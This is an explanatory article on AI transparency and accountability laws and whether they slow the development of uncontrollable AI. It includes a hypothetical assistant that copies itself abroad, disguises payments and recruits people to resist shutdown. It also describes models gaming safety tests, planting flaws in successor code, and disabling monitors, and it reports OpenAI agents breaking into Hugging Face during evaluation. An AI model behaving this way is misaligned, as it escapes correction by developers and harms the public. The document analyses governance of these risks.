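# Transparency and accountability rules for AI, and whether they could slow the development of uncontrollable systems

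## The rules and the argument that they buy time

Transparency and accountability rules for artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that build the most capable AI systems to publish their safety practices, let outsiders check them, report dangerous incidents and answer for harm. Most of these rules are new. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California's governor signed a disclosure law that September, and New York's signed a similar one in December. The usual argument for such rules is that the public and its government need to know what the companies are building. Some supporters also argue that the rules could buy time, because the AI systems that would be hardest to control are also the ones whose safety is hardest to demonstrate. They expect a duty to demonstrate safety to delay those systems the longest.

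The rules mostly concern frontier developers, the handful of companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable general models.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model goes through four stages, and a rule can take effect at any of them. In training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Further training rewards it for giving useful answers and completing tasks. A large training run takes months and many thousands of specialized chips. Testing overlaps with training, and the developer checks, for example, whether the model can write working attack software and whether it stays within its instructions. The developer's own staff then start using the model, and finally the developer may release it to customers.

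Outsiders know least about the internal use of AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Regulators can learn about a released product from user complaints, press coverage and outside research, but they learn about internal use only if the company chooses to disclose it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Employees may work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's private code or launch training runs. Much of this work is AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". If AI systems came to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, researchers would call the repeating cycle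 recursive self-improvement.

Many laws impose duties when a company "deploys" a model, so whether they cover models used only inside the company can depend on how they define that word. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, found that in most cases the term could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use.

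Lawmakers also need a way to pick out frontier models before anybody knows what each one can do. Many use a compute threshold, an amount of calculation in training above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rough estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that learned from 30 trillion fragments would have taken about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nine times the threshold in the European Union's law and just under the 10²⁶ threshold in California's.

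Such a threshold is useful because a developer can work out the figure before the run starts, but the amount of computation used in training is only a rough proxy for danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that oversight becomes harder once progress stops coming mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest part of a training run. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would make the exact size of any one run matter less.

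A developer that exceeds the compute threshold in a disclosure law must give the public some information but may continue training. A cap on compute uses the same unit but is much stronger, because it would forbid larger runs altogether.

### What makes a system uncontrollable

In 2022 the German writer Karl von Wendt proposed defining an AI as uncontrollable if it can avoid or counter nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or restrict what it does. This definition depends very little on how intelligent the system is. The system need not be conscious or outperform people at everything, but it must be skilled enough to prevent them from stopping it.

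An AI system can be faulty and still be controllable. In *The surprising thing AI engineers will tell you if you let them*, the New York Times columnist Klein (2023) imagined a personal assistant whose owner asks for a table at the hottest restaurant in town. The assistant calculates that the only way to get one is to cause a disruption that makes a third of the night's diners cancel. That assistant is faulty, perhaps alarmingly so, but its owner can close the account and the company that runs it can switch it off.

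Now suppose that when the company tries to switch it off, the assistant has already copied itself to rented computers in several countries, disguised the payments, and persuaded a few people to restart it whenever a copy goes down. The company, the hosting firms and the police try to stop it, but nearly all their attempts fail. Even though its only goal is to arrange dinner for two, this assistant meets von Wendt's definition.

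The phrase "nearly all" makes the definition imprecise. A system that gets past one safeguard but is stopped by the next does not qualify, and nobody has said how many it would have to defeat. The property is also hard to test, because a fair test requires trying to stop the system, and a system able to defeat its overseers might also be able to recognize the test and comply until it was over. A developer can show fairly easily that a translation program is harmless, but it is much harder to show that a highly capable agent would accept correction when it mattered. The delay argument depends on this difference.

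### Four kinds of rule

The rules now in force or under discussion come in four kinds.

- A disclosure duty makes a developer publish information or give it to a regulator. California's SB 53, for instance, makes large developers publish a safety framework, which is a written policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a test shows danger.
- An audit rule brings in an independent party to examine whether a developer's safety claims and practices are true and adequate, as Illinois's law does once a year.
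- Accountability after harm makes the developer answer to someone who can impose consequences. If a company's model helped an intruder to steal a hospital's records, the hospital might sue the company for its losses.
- A power to block lets a public body stop a model from going into training, use or release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over medicines: no company may sell a new drug until the agency has looked at the trial results and approved it.

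Only a power to block can stop a developer directly. Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its new model would resist correction. Under a disclosure duty, the developer has to report the result but may then release the model immediately. An auditor can report that the tests were poor, and a court can award damages after the model has caused harm. The law may fine a company for hiding a bad result, but a company that discloses the result has complied.

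Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, make the same distinction in regulatory theory. They define approval regulation as requiring a firm to test its product and then using the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Rules can require testing, audits and disclosure without giving the regulator that decision. Their example is Executive Order 14110, which required US developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order gave no official the power to block a model that tested badly. Carpenter and Ezell add that the power to require tests and the power to withhold approval strengthen each other. A drug regulator can insist on well-run trials because the company needs its approval, and a regulator that cannot withhold approval has less leverage to demand good testing.

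### The argument in five premises

The delay argument is that transparency and accountability rules postpone the development of uncontrollable AI systems. It holds for a given rule only if five things are true.

1. Selectivity: the rule burdens dangerous systems more than harmless ones, because their safety is harder to show. A rule that added two months to every model alike would slow AI down without favoring the safer kinds.
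2. Timing: the rule takes effect before the danger arises, in training or internal use and not only at release. A check at release comes too late for a system that escapes from the developer's own computers.
3. Compliance: developers obey the rule, or someone can make them.
4. Rivals: developers and countries outside the rule do not simply build the same system instead.
5. Use of time: the time gained is long enough, and people spend it on making systems controllable.

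The argument depends on five premises. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. But each premise can also hold in part, which this calculation ignores. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticized a habit among people who worry about AI of treating a regulation as worthless unless it would obstruct every dangerous project. Grace argued that real effects come in finite amounts. A rule that two out of three developers obey may still cause some delay, and it is then useful to know how much.

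### How a rule could cause delay without forbidding anything

The rules most obviously cause delay by creating work, since somebody has to run the tests, write up the results and answer the auditor's questions. Carpenter and Ezell observe that even where a regulator holds a veto, most of the cost comes from the experiments beforehand, and little from the decision itself. Even for a project as small as a survey Grace ran, Grace guessed that European data rules and research-ethics procedures accounted for more than half of the effort. But this work causes delay only when something has to wait for it. Writing a safety report during the training run costs the company money but adds no delay, while a three-week test that must finish before release can delay the release by three weeks.

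Fear of lawsuits could add to that, because a plaintiff's lawyer can compare the commitments in a company's published safety framework with what the company did. A developer that expects this comparison may run another round of tests. Klein argued for liability in general on the grounds that companies would take much more care if they bore at least some of the cost of what their models do. This pressure is presumably weakest for the worst outcomes, since a company cannot pay damages for a catastrophe that ruins it and everyone else.

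Public findings can also embarrass a company into waiting. Kwon and Casper note that companies often make real improvements when problems with a released product become visible, but that internal use faces no such pressure. This is one reason some researchers want disclosure to cover models before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that no standard procedure exists for reporting on models used inside the laboratories, and proposes what such reports should contain.

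The remaining way the rules could buy time is by prompting government action. Disclosure produces evidence that alarms legislators or officials, who then adopt stronger measures. An episode from April 2026 suggests that this can happen fast. Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper for the first time. The episode doesn't show whether a legal duty would make a company disclose such news if it preferred to keep quiet.

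By this route, the disclosure rule itself may not delay anything. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) recommends reporting and transparency rules for a similar reason, because they build a government's capacity to act later without creating large barriers to innovation now. Someone who hopes the law won't slow development can therefore support it alongside someone who believes the delay argument.

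A more speculative proposal would use transparency to weaken the incentive to race. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which laboratories must make their internal models available to one another. In its example, Anthropic is ahead in coding models and Google DeepMind is ahead in scientific data. DeepMind could use Anthropic's coding model, but Anthropic could not use DeepMind's data, so DeepMind would build the better scientific AI. Being first to automate AI research would no longer be worthwhile, so every laboratory would invest less in it, and development would slow without a rule requiring it. Sharing internal models goes far beyond publishing a safety policy, and companies would presumably fight hard against giving their best models to competitors.

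### Where the argument came from

Grace's December 2022 essay was an early attempt to persuade people who feared AI to take the idea of slowing it down seriously. Many of them had treated the idea as hopeless or extreme. Grace counted three things as slowing down: less AI progress in general, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. The last is close to the delay argument, because work would have to wait until it was shown to be safe. Grace also collected three objections that critics of the rules still use: careful countries would lose an arms race to careless ones, regulators would not understand what they were regulating, and safety research might be most productive just before dangerous AI arrives, so an earlier delay would gain little.

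Others wanted almost any regulation that would slow AI down. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, a LessWrong post from the same period, first proposed lobbying for burdensome regulation on whatever grounds would persuade politicians, including job losses and biased algorithms. A year later its author called that version careless and emotional, and preferred to require that new systems be reasonably interpretable (open to inspection of how they reach their outputs) and pass a set of safety benchmarks. The author also wanted an eventual hard cap on training compute, lowered over time to offset more efficient algorithms. The revised proposal focuses on slowing systems that cannot be shown to be safe, rather than all AI progress, and its requirements look a lot like a power to block those systems instead of just a burden on developers.

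The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2023, through Klein's column. Klein reported that person after person in the AI industry wanted regulation, "especially if it slows them down". Their reason, which has hardly changed since, was that competition forced every company to go too fast and cut corners. No company could slow to a safe pace alone without risking irrelevance, they said, so a government would have to slow them all. Klein's list of priorities included audits and liability. Klein also gave a version of the selectivity premise, writing that if the builders of a new kind of nuclear plant could get no accurate readings on whether the core was about to blow up, they should not build it. The column is thin evidence of what the industry thought, because Klein names none of these people and does not say how many there were.

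On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatures at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. The delay argument is more modest than this request for a way to slow development deliberately. It is also more convenient for its supporters, who hope for some of the same effect from rules that legislatures were already passing for other reasons.

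Supporters of restraint disagree about how much to expect from national law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and later expand it into international coordination. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from the same year, is more hopeful about domestic than international rules, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense".

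### The case that disclosure speeds AI up

A transparency rule might speed up AI development, whereas the argument so far assumes that at worst it would slow development only a little. People hesitate to rely on a product whose risks they cannot judge, and a rule that reassures them removes that hesitation.

*Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) formalizes this idea. It models a market in which a regulator must approve each product, and concludes that consumers would use more of the products even if regulation made them little or no safer. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009), gives the steps most clearly. Nobody in the model knows a product's true quality. The firm's knowledge is equivalent to having seen θ successes in n trials, so its best guess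 at the quality is θ/n. One more successful test raises the guess to (θ + 1)/(n + 1), and a failed one lowers it to θ/(n + 1). The regulator sets a bar, k, slightly above the firm's starting guess.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 4, n is 10 and k is 0.41, and ignore that the firm knows a little more than the regulator. The estimate for the product starts at 0.40, below k, so the product would fail. The firm would have sold it as it was, but now has to pay for a test. If the test succeeds, the estimate rises to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the regulator approves. The test doesn't improve the product, but everybody now knows more about it, and in the model that is enough to make consumers more likely to try approved products and quicker to switch to better ones.

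The history of medicine fits the theory. AI Now Institute (2024) describes how the FDA turned an American market of snake-oil sellers and quack doctors into one where people travel from around the world to buy.

Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that a weak rule leads to faster development than no rule at all. A bank, for example, would like to give some of its work to AI agents but cannot tell how risky they are. After the developer publishes a safety framework, an auditor signs a report and a regulator receives the developer's filings, the bank signs the contract, and the revenue helps to pay for the next training run. The developer can also answer its critics by saying that it complies with the law. Voters worry less, so the alarm that might have produced a power to block fades. Since the rule forbids nothing, it causes no delay to offset these effects.

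The theory's support for this is less clear. Carpenter and colleagues modeled a regulator that can both compel tests and refuse approval. In their account, buyers' confidence comes from tests that firms run because the regulator might refuse approval. Without that veto, firms have less reason to run the tests, so buyers have less basis for confidence, though they may not notice the difference. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that their draft models only one firm and leaves out some of the costs of regulation.

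Evidence on public trust is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, cites a Portuguese survey that found transparency and strong regulation to be the most important elements in building trust. It also cites a Belgian experiment in which general information about AI ethics barely changed trust or policy support, and people's earlier attitudes mattered more. Both studies dealt with AI in public administration. A bank choosing a supplier, or a voter reading about a frontier laboratory, may react differently.

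Transparency and accountability rules could therefore slow AI development or speed it up, and we can't tell which without looking at a particular rule. Assessing a rule means working out what it requires, whether it delays training, internal use or release, how long any delay lasts, and whether the delay affects the systems that people would find hardest to stop.

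## California's disclosure law

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*. A stricter bill that failed a year earlier would have imposed duties before training began, which the enacted law mostly does not do. Comparing the two therefore helps test the timing premise.

### The bill that failed

Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut everything down, including the training run. It would also have had to send its safety plan to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety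 bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held the company liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each company every year.

Another clause of the bill mattered more for delay. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model, or to use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. Critical harm roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A company would therefore have had to assess that risk after training a model and before letting its own researchers use it for work such as writing code. It would not have needed official approval in advance, although the attorney general could have asked a court to step in.

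It is hard to say how long SB 1047 would have delayed developers. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. A company can write a policy while it is still buying chips and collecting data. The harm assessment would probably have taken longer for a capable agent than for a weak one, and the argument that such rules could slow the development of uncontrollable systems depends on that difference.

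Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had already taken the unusual step of intervening in the state debate, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

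Newsom's main objection was that the cost of training is a poor guide to danger, so a rule based on cost would delay some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. But the objection applies at least as strongly to the law he signed a year later, which kept the same compute threshold and excused smaller companies from most of its requirements.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that a new bill, SB 53, would follow those recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed state bills that month and found that several in other states had also shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Newsom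 signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that passed the computing threshold but had only $40 million in revenue would have to publish a short report when it released a model, but would not need a safety framework.

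A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The statute lists topics the framework must cover but lets the company decide how to address each one. The topics include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it guards unreleased models against theft.

The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.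 The law therefore requires companies to say how they would deal with something close to an uncontrollable system, if the expected damage is large enough.

Frontier developers must also publish a report on each new model before or when they release it, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) points out that a system card, the technical document developers already tend to publish with a new model, can serve as this report.

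Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential and are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

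The following table shows when these duties fall due, along with the duty to report serious incidents.

| Duty | When it falls due | What has to wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Whatever the company's own framework says must wait |
| Publish a report on a new model | At or before release | Release |
| Send a summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
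| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing |

The release report is the only document that directly delays anything, and a company can write it while it finishes testing. Any longer delay has to come from the company's own framework. Suppose a framework bars employees from using a model with dangerous hacking skills until the company has tightened its security, which takes six weeks. SB 53 makes that promise a legal duty, so the company must delay internal use for six weeks. But the company chose to make the promise and can withdraw it without anyone's permission. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

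### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a dangerous model months before anyone outside the company does, so whistleblower protection could in principle help the law take effect before the model is released. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

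The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who discovers that a model has been disabling its monitoring software qualifies. An engineer who maintains the company's computers and notices the same thing in the logs probably does not, nor does a contractor hired to do the testing. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An older California statute already protects employees who report suspected breaches of law, so the engineer could rely on that if the company had broken its own framework. Employees outside safety roles have the least protection when the danger is real but the company has broken no rule, which may well happen when companies write the rules themselves.

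### What the legislature took out

The narrower whistleblower clause was one of several late changes. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made in good faith. Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they result in actual harm. The final law dropped an earlier draft's requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

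The most important amendment for the timing premise concerned internal models. The previous text would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of models used inside the company. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers replaced this duty with the confidential summaries. A company worried about its trade secrets had good reason to prefer that. Disclosure might cause delay by exposing companies to public embarrassment, but confidential summaries remove that pressure for internal use.

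### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter, but its final version is close to California's law. The version described in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* applied to companies spending over $100 million to train the most capable models, and it would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed that prohibition and adopted most of SB 53's structure. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the act now applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models above 10²⁶ operations that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly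 in New York. It takes effect in January 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. For example, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. For the delay argument, the loss of the prohibition matters more than these differences, because the prohibition was the only part of the act that could have kept a finished model off the market.

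### The first year in force

SB 53 built on what companies were already doing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published safety frameworks after an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in 2024, well before any American law required one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state laws that passed mirrored existing industry practice, while stricter bills failed. A law that mostly requires what companies already do will add little work, and therefore little delay, but it can still stop a company from quietly abandoning the practice later.

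Anthropic responded to the law with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the framework's list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the company has withdrawn the first three from its hosting site. Readers therefore cannot check the listed changes against the earlier texts.

Companies have used their freedom to revise their frameworks to weaken or remove commitments. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from several developers and traced 710 commitments through the revisions. A change counted as material if, for example, it altered who had to act, how strong the obligation was or what would trigger it. Changing "we will commission outside tests" to "we may" would count. About 75 percent of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Nearly two-thirds of material changes did not appear clearly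 in the company's own account of the revision, and companies left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70 percent against 52). Some of these revisions came before SB 53 took effect, so the figures cannot measure the law's influence. A Claude model did the first round of classification, and no other person independently checked Zhu's judgments.

The law requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but this may not correct the habit. Zhu points out that a reader who wants to hold a company to its commitments needs a list of what changed, whereas a justification explains why.

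The first public accusation of a breach came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that rating against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

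The disagreement reveals a problem with the selectivity premise. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Under the delay argument, this uncertainty should slow a company down, because the company must show that its model is safe. But as OpenAI read the framework, extra precautions were required only when there were signs of a particular danger. Without convincing evidence that the model was autonomous, the company could release it without the safeguards. Uncertainty delays a model only if the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and SB 53 lets each developer decide where that burden lies.

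The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. They can choose their own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as they follow it and don't lie about it. If Johnston's group was right, complying with the law would have delayed the release until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI instead released the model and kept it on the market.

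There is no public evidence that SB 53 has delayed a training run or a release. The most thorough review of the law's first year, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues, opens with that year's striking advances in AI and with dangers that were no longer hypothetical. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The review's summary mentions no training run or release that the law delayed.

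A small delay caused by SB 53 could have gone unnoticed. Companies seldom explain why a release date slipped, and an extra week spent on a system card would look like ordinary preparation. Delays are easier to spot in Europe, where a model may arrive later than in the United States or not at all, as *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) describes. There is no similar comparison for California, because the large developers do not hold models back from their home state while selling them elsewhere. But if SB 53 had added months to a major project, someone in the industry would probably have complained publicly.

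### Models used inside the company

SB 53 covers internal use of AI more fully than many disclosure laws do. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also address the possibility that a model will get around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked this requirement to growing concern about AI systems evading safety controls.

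The law has much less effect on how companies use models internally. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a release report for a model it keeps to itself. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so each company decides how many employees or how much computing counts as extensive use. Companies can submit the quarterly summary after the use it describes has begun.

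If a company starts using a new model for AI research on January 5 and sends its next summary on March 31, the state may know nothing about the model for 12 weeks. During that time the model could help write the training code for its successor, and if it tended to resist correction, it would have many chances to plant flaws in that code. An official who read the summary in April could ask questions, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop the work.

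Developers can start using a model internally before they finish developing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* quotes Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A rule that applies only after development ends would not cover that use.

The law's first serious test involving AI that had not yet been released went badly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho reports that the state considered the break-in too minor to require reporting under SB 53. Wiener, whose original bill Newsom had vetoed, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

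Researchers have suggested what a more useful report on internal use would contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that SB 53 requires summaries without specifying what information about the models belongs in them. Its list of disclosures covers four areas:

- Capabilities: how the internal model differs from the public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, and how much of the company's computing power it uses.
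- Usage: what work the model does, how long it runs without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.
- Safeguards: how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool the monitors.
- Governance: who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves alarmingly.

These details would be far more useful to an official than a general assurance that the risk is low. If a company reported that its models worked for days without supervision and that people reviewed only a tenth of their changes to the training code, the official would know where to look first. Outsiders can also find faults that a company has missed. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered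 several new vulnerabilities.

More disclosure could also intensify the race between companies. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to its own research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. The paper therefore proposes sending the most sensitive figures privately to regulators or trusted outsiders and publishing only summaries. That seems sensible, but public pressure would then do little to slow internal use. Officials would have to act on the private reports, which California's officials lack the power to do.

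*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar federal framework, proposed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give the federal government a closer look at the work most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement. Disclosure alone would still let that work continue while officials studied the reports. A rule fully meets the timing premise only if it requires some step, such as an assessment or an outside test, before internal use, as SB 1047 would have done.

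### The case that SB 53 was never meant to delay anything

Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably answer that this is the wrong test. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose what they know, so that lawmakers can base later rules on that information. The report says that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

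Several people who worked on the report now have a stake in how the law works. One of its writers has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings.

Some people who would dislike a law that slowed AI down also support this approach, partly because it does not cause delay. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs to address risks as they emerge. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

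Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". The group worries that Congress might adopt SB 53, which its defenders call a first step, as the national standard and treat the matter as settled.

The defenders' answer is a good reason to keep SB 53, but they no longer claim that the law itself buys time. They hope instead that its disclosures will lead to rules that do, which has not happened yet. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which *Trust but Verify* says SB 53 inspired, but these copy the law rather than respond to the information in its filings. No official summaries of those filings have been published yet. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly, anonymized account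 of the safety incidents reported to it, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The quarterly summaries on internal use will stay confidential.

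## Illinois's yearly outside audit

California's legislature dropped a yearly outside audit requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill in 2025. Illinois enacted one on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

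An audit should be a good test of the selectivity premise. A developer can word a disclosure to suit itself, but it has to satisfy an outside auditor, which should take longer when the system's safety is hard to show.

### What the act requires

Much of SB 315 repeats California's law. Its heaviest duties fall on the same large developers, and it requires the same kinds of safety framework, release report and quarterly summary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires each of these companies to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. This duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework duty starts on the same day, a year after the act takes effect. The act sets no deadline for completing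 the audit, so the first published report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Other audits may come sooner, since several developers have promised them to the White House and bills in Congress would require them nationwide.

The auditor must determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. Suppose a company's framework bars employees from using any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test until the security team has signed off. The auditor checks that the company ran the test and that the security team signed off before employees used the model. If both are true, the company has complied, even if the threshold should have been 40. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, so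 a good auditor could reveal a lot about a badly run safety team.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. But it may restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The act doesn't mention the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests would have to argue that the tests were reasonably necessary to judge compliance.

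Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. State officials can ask for the report too, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

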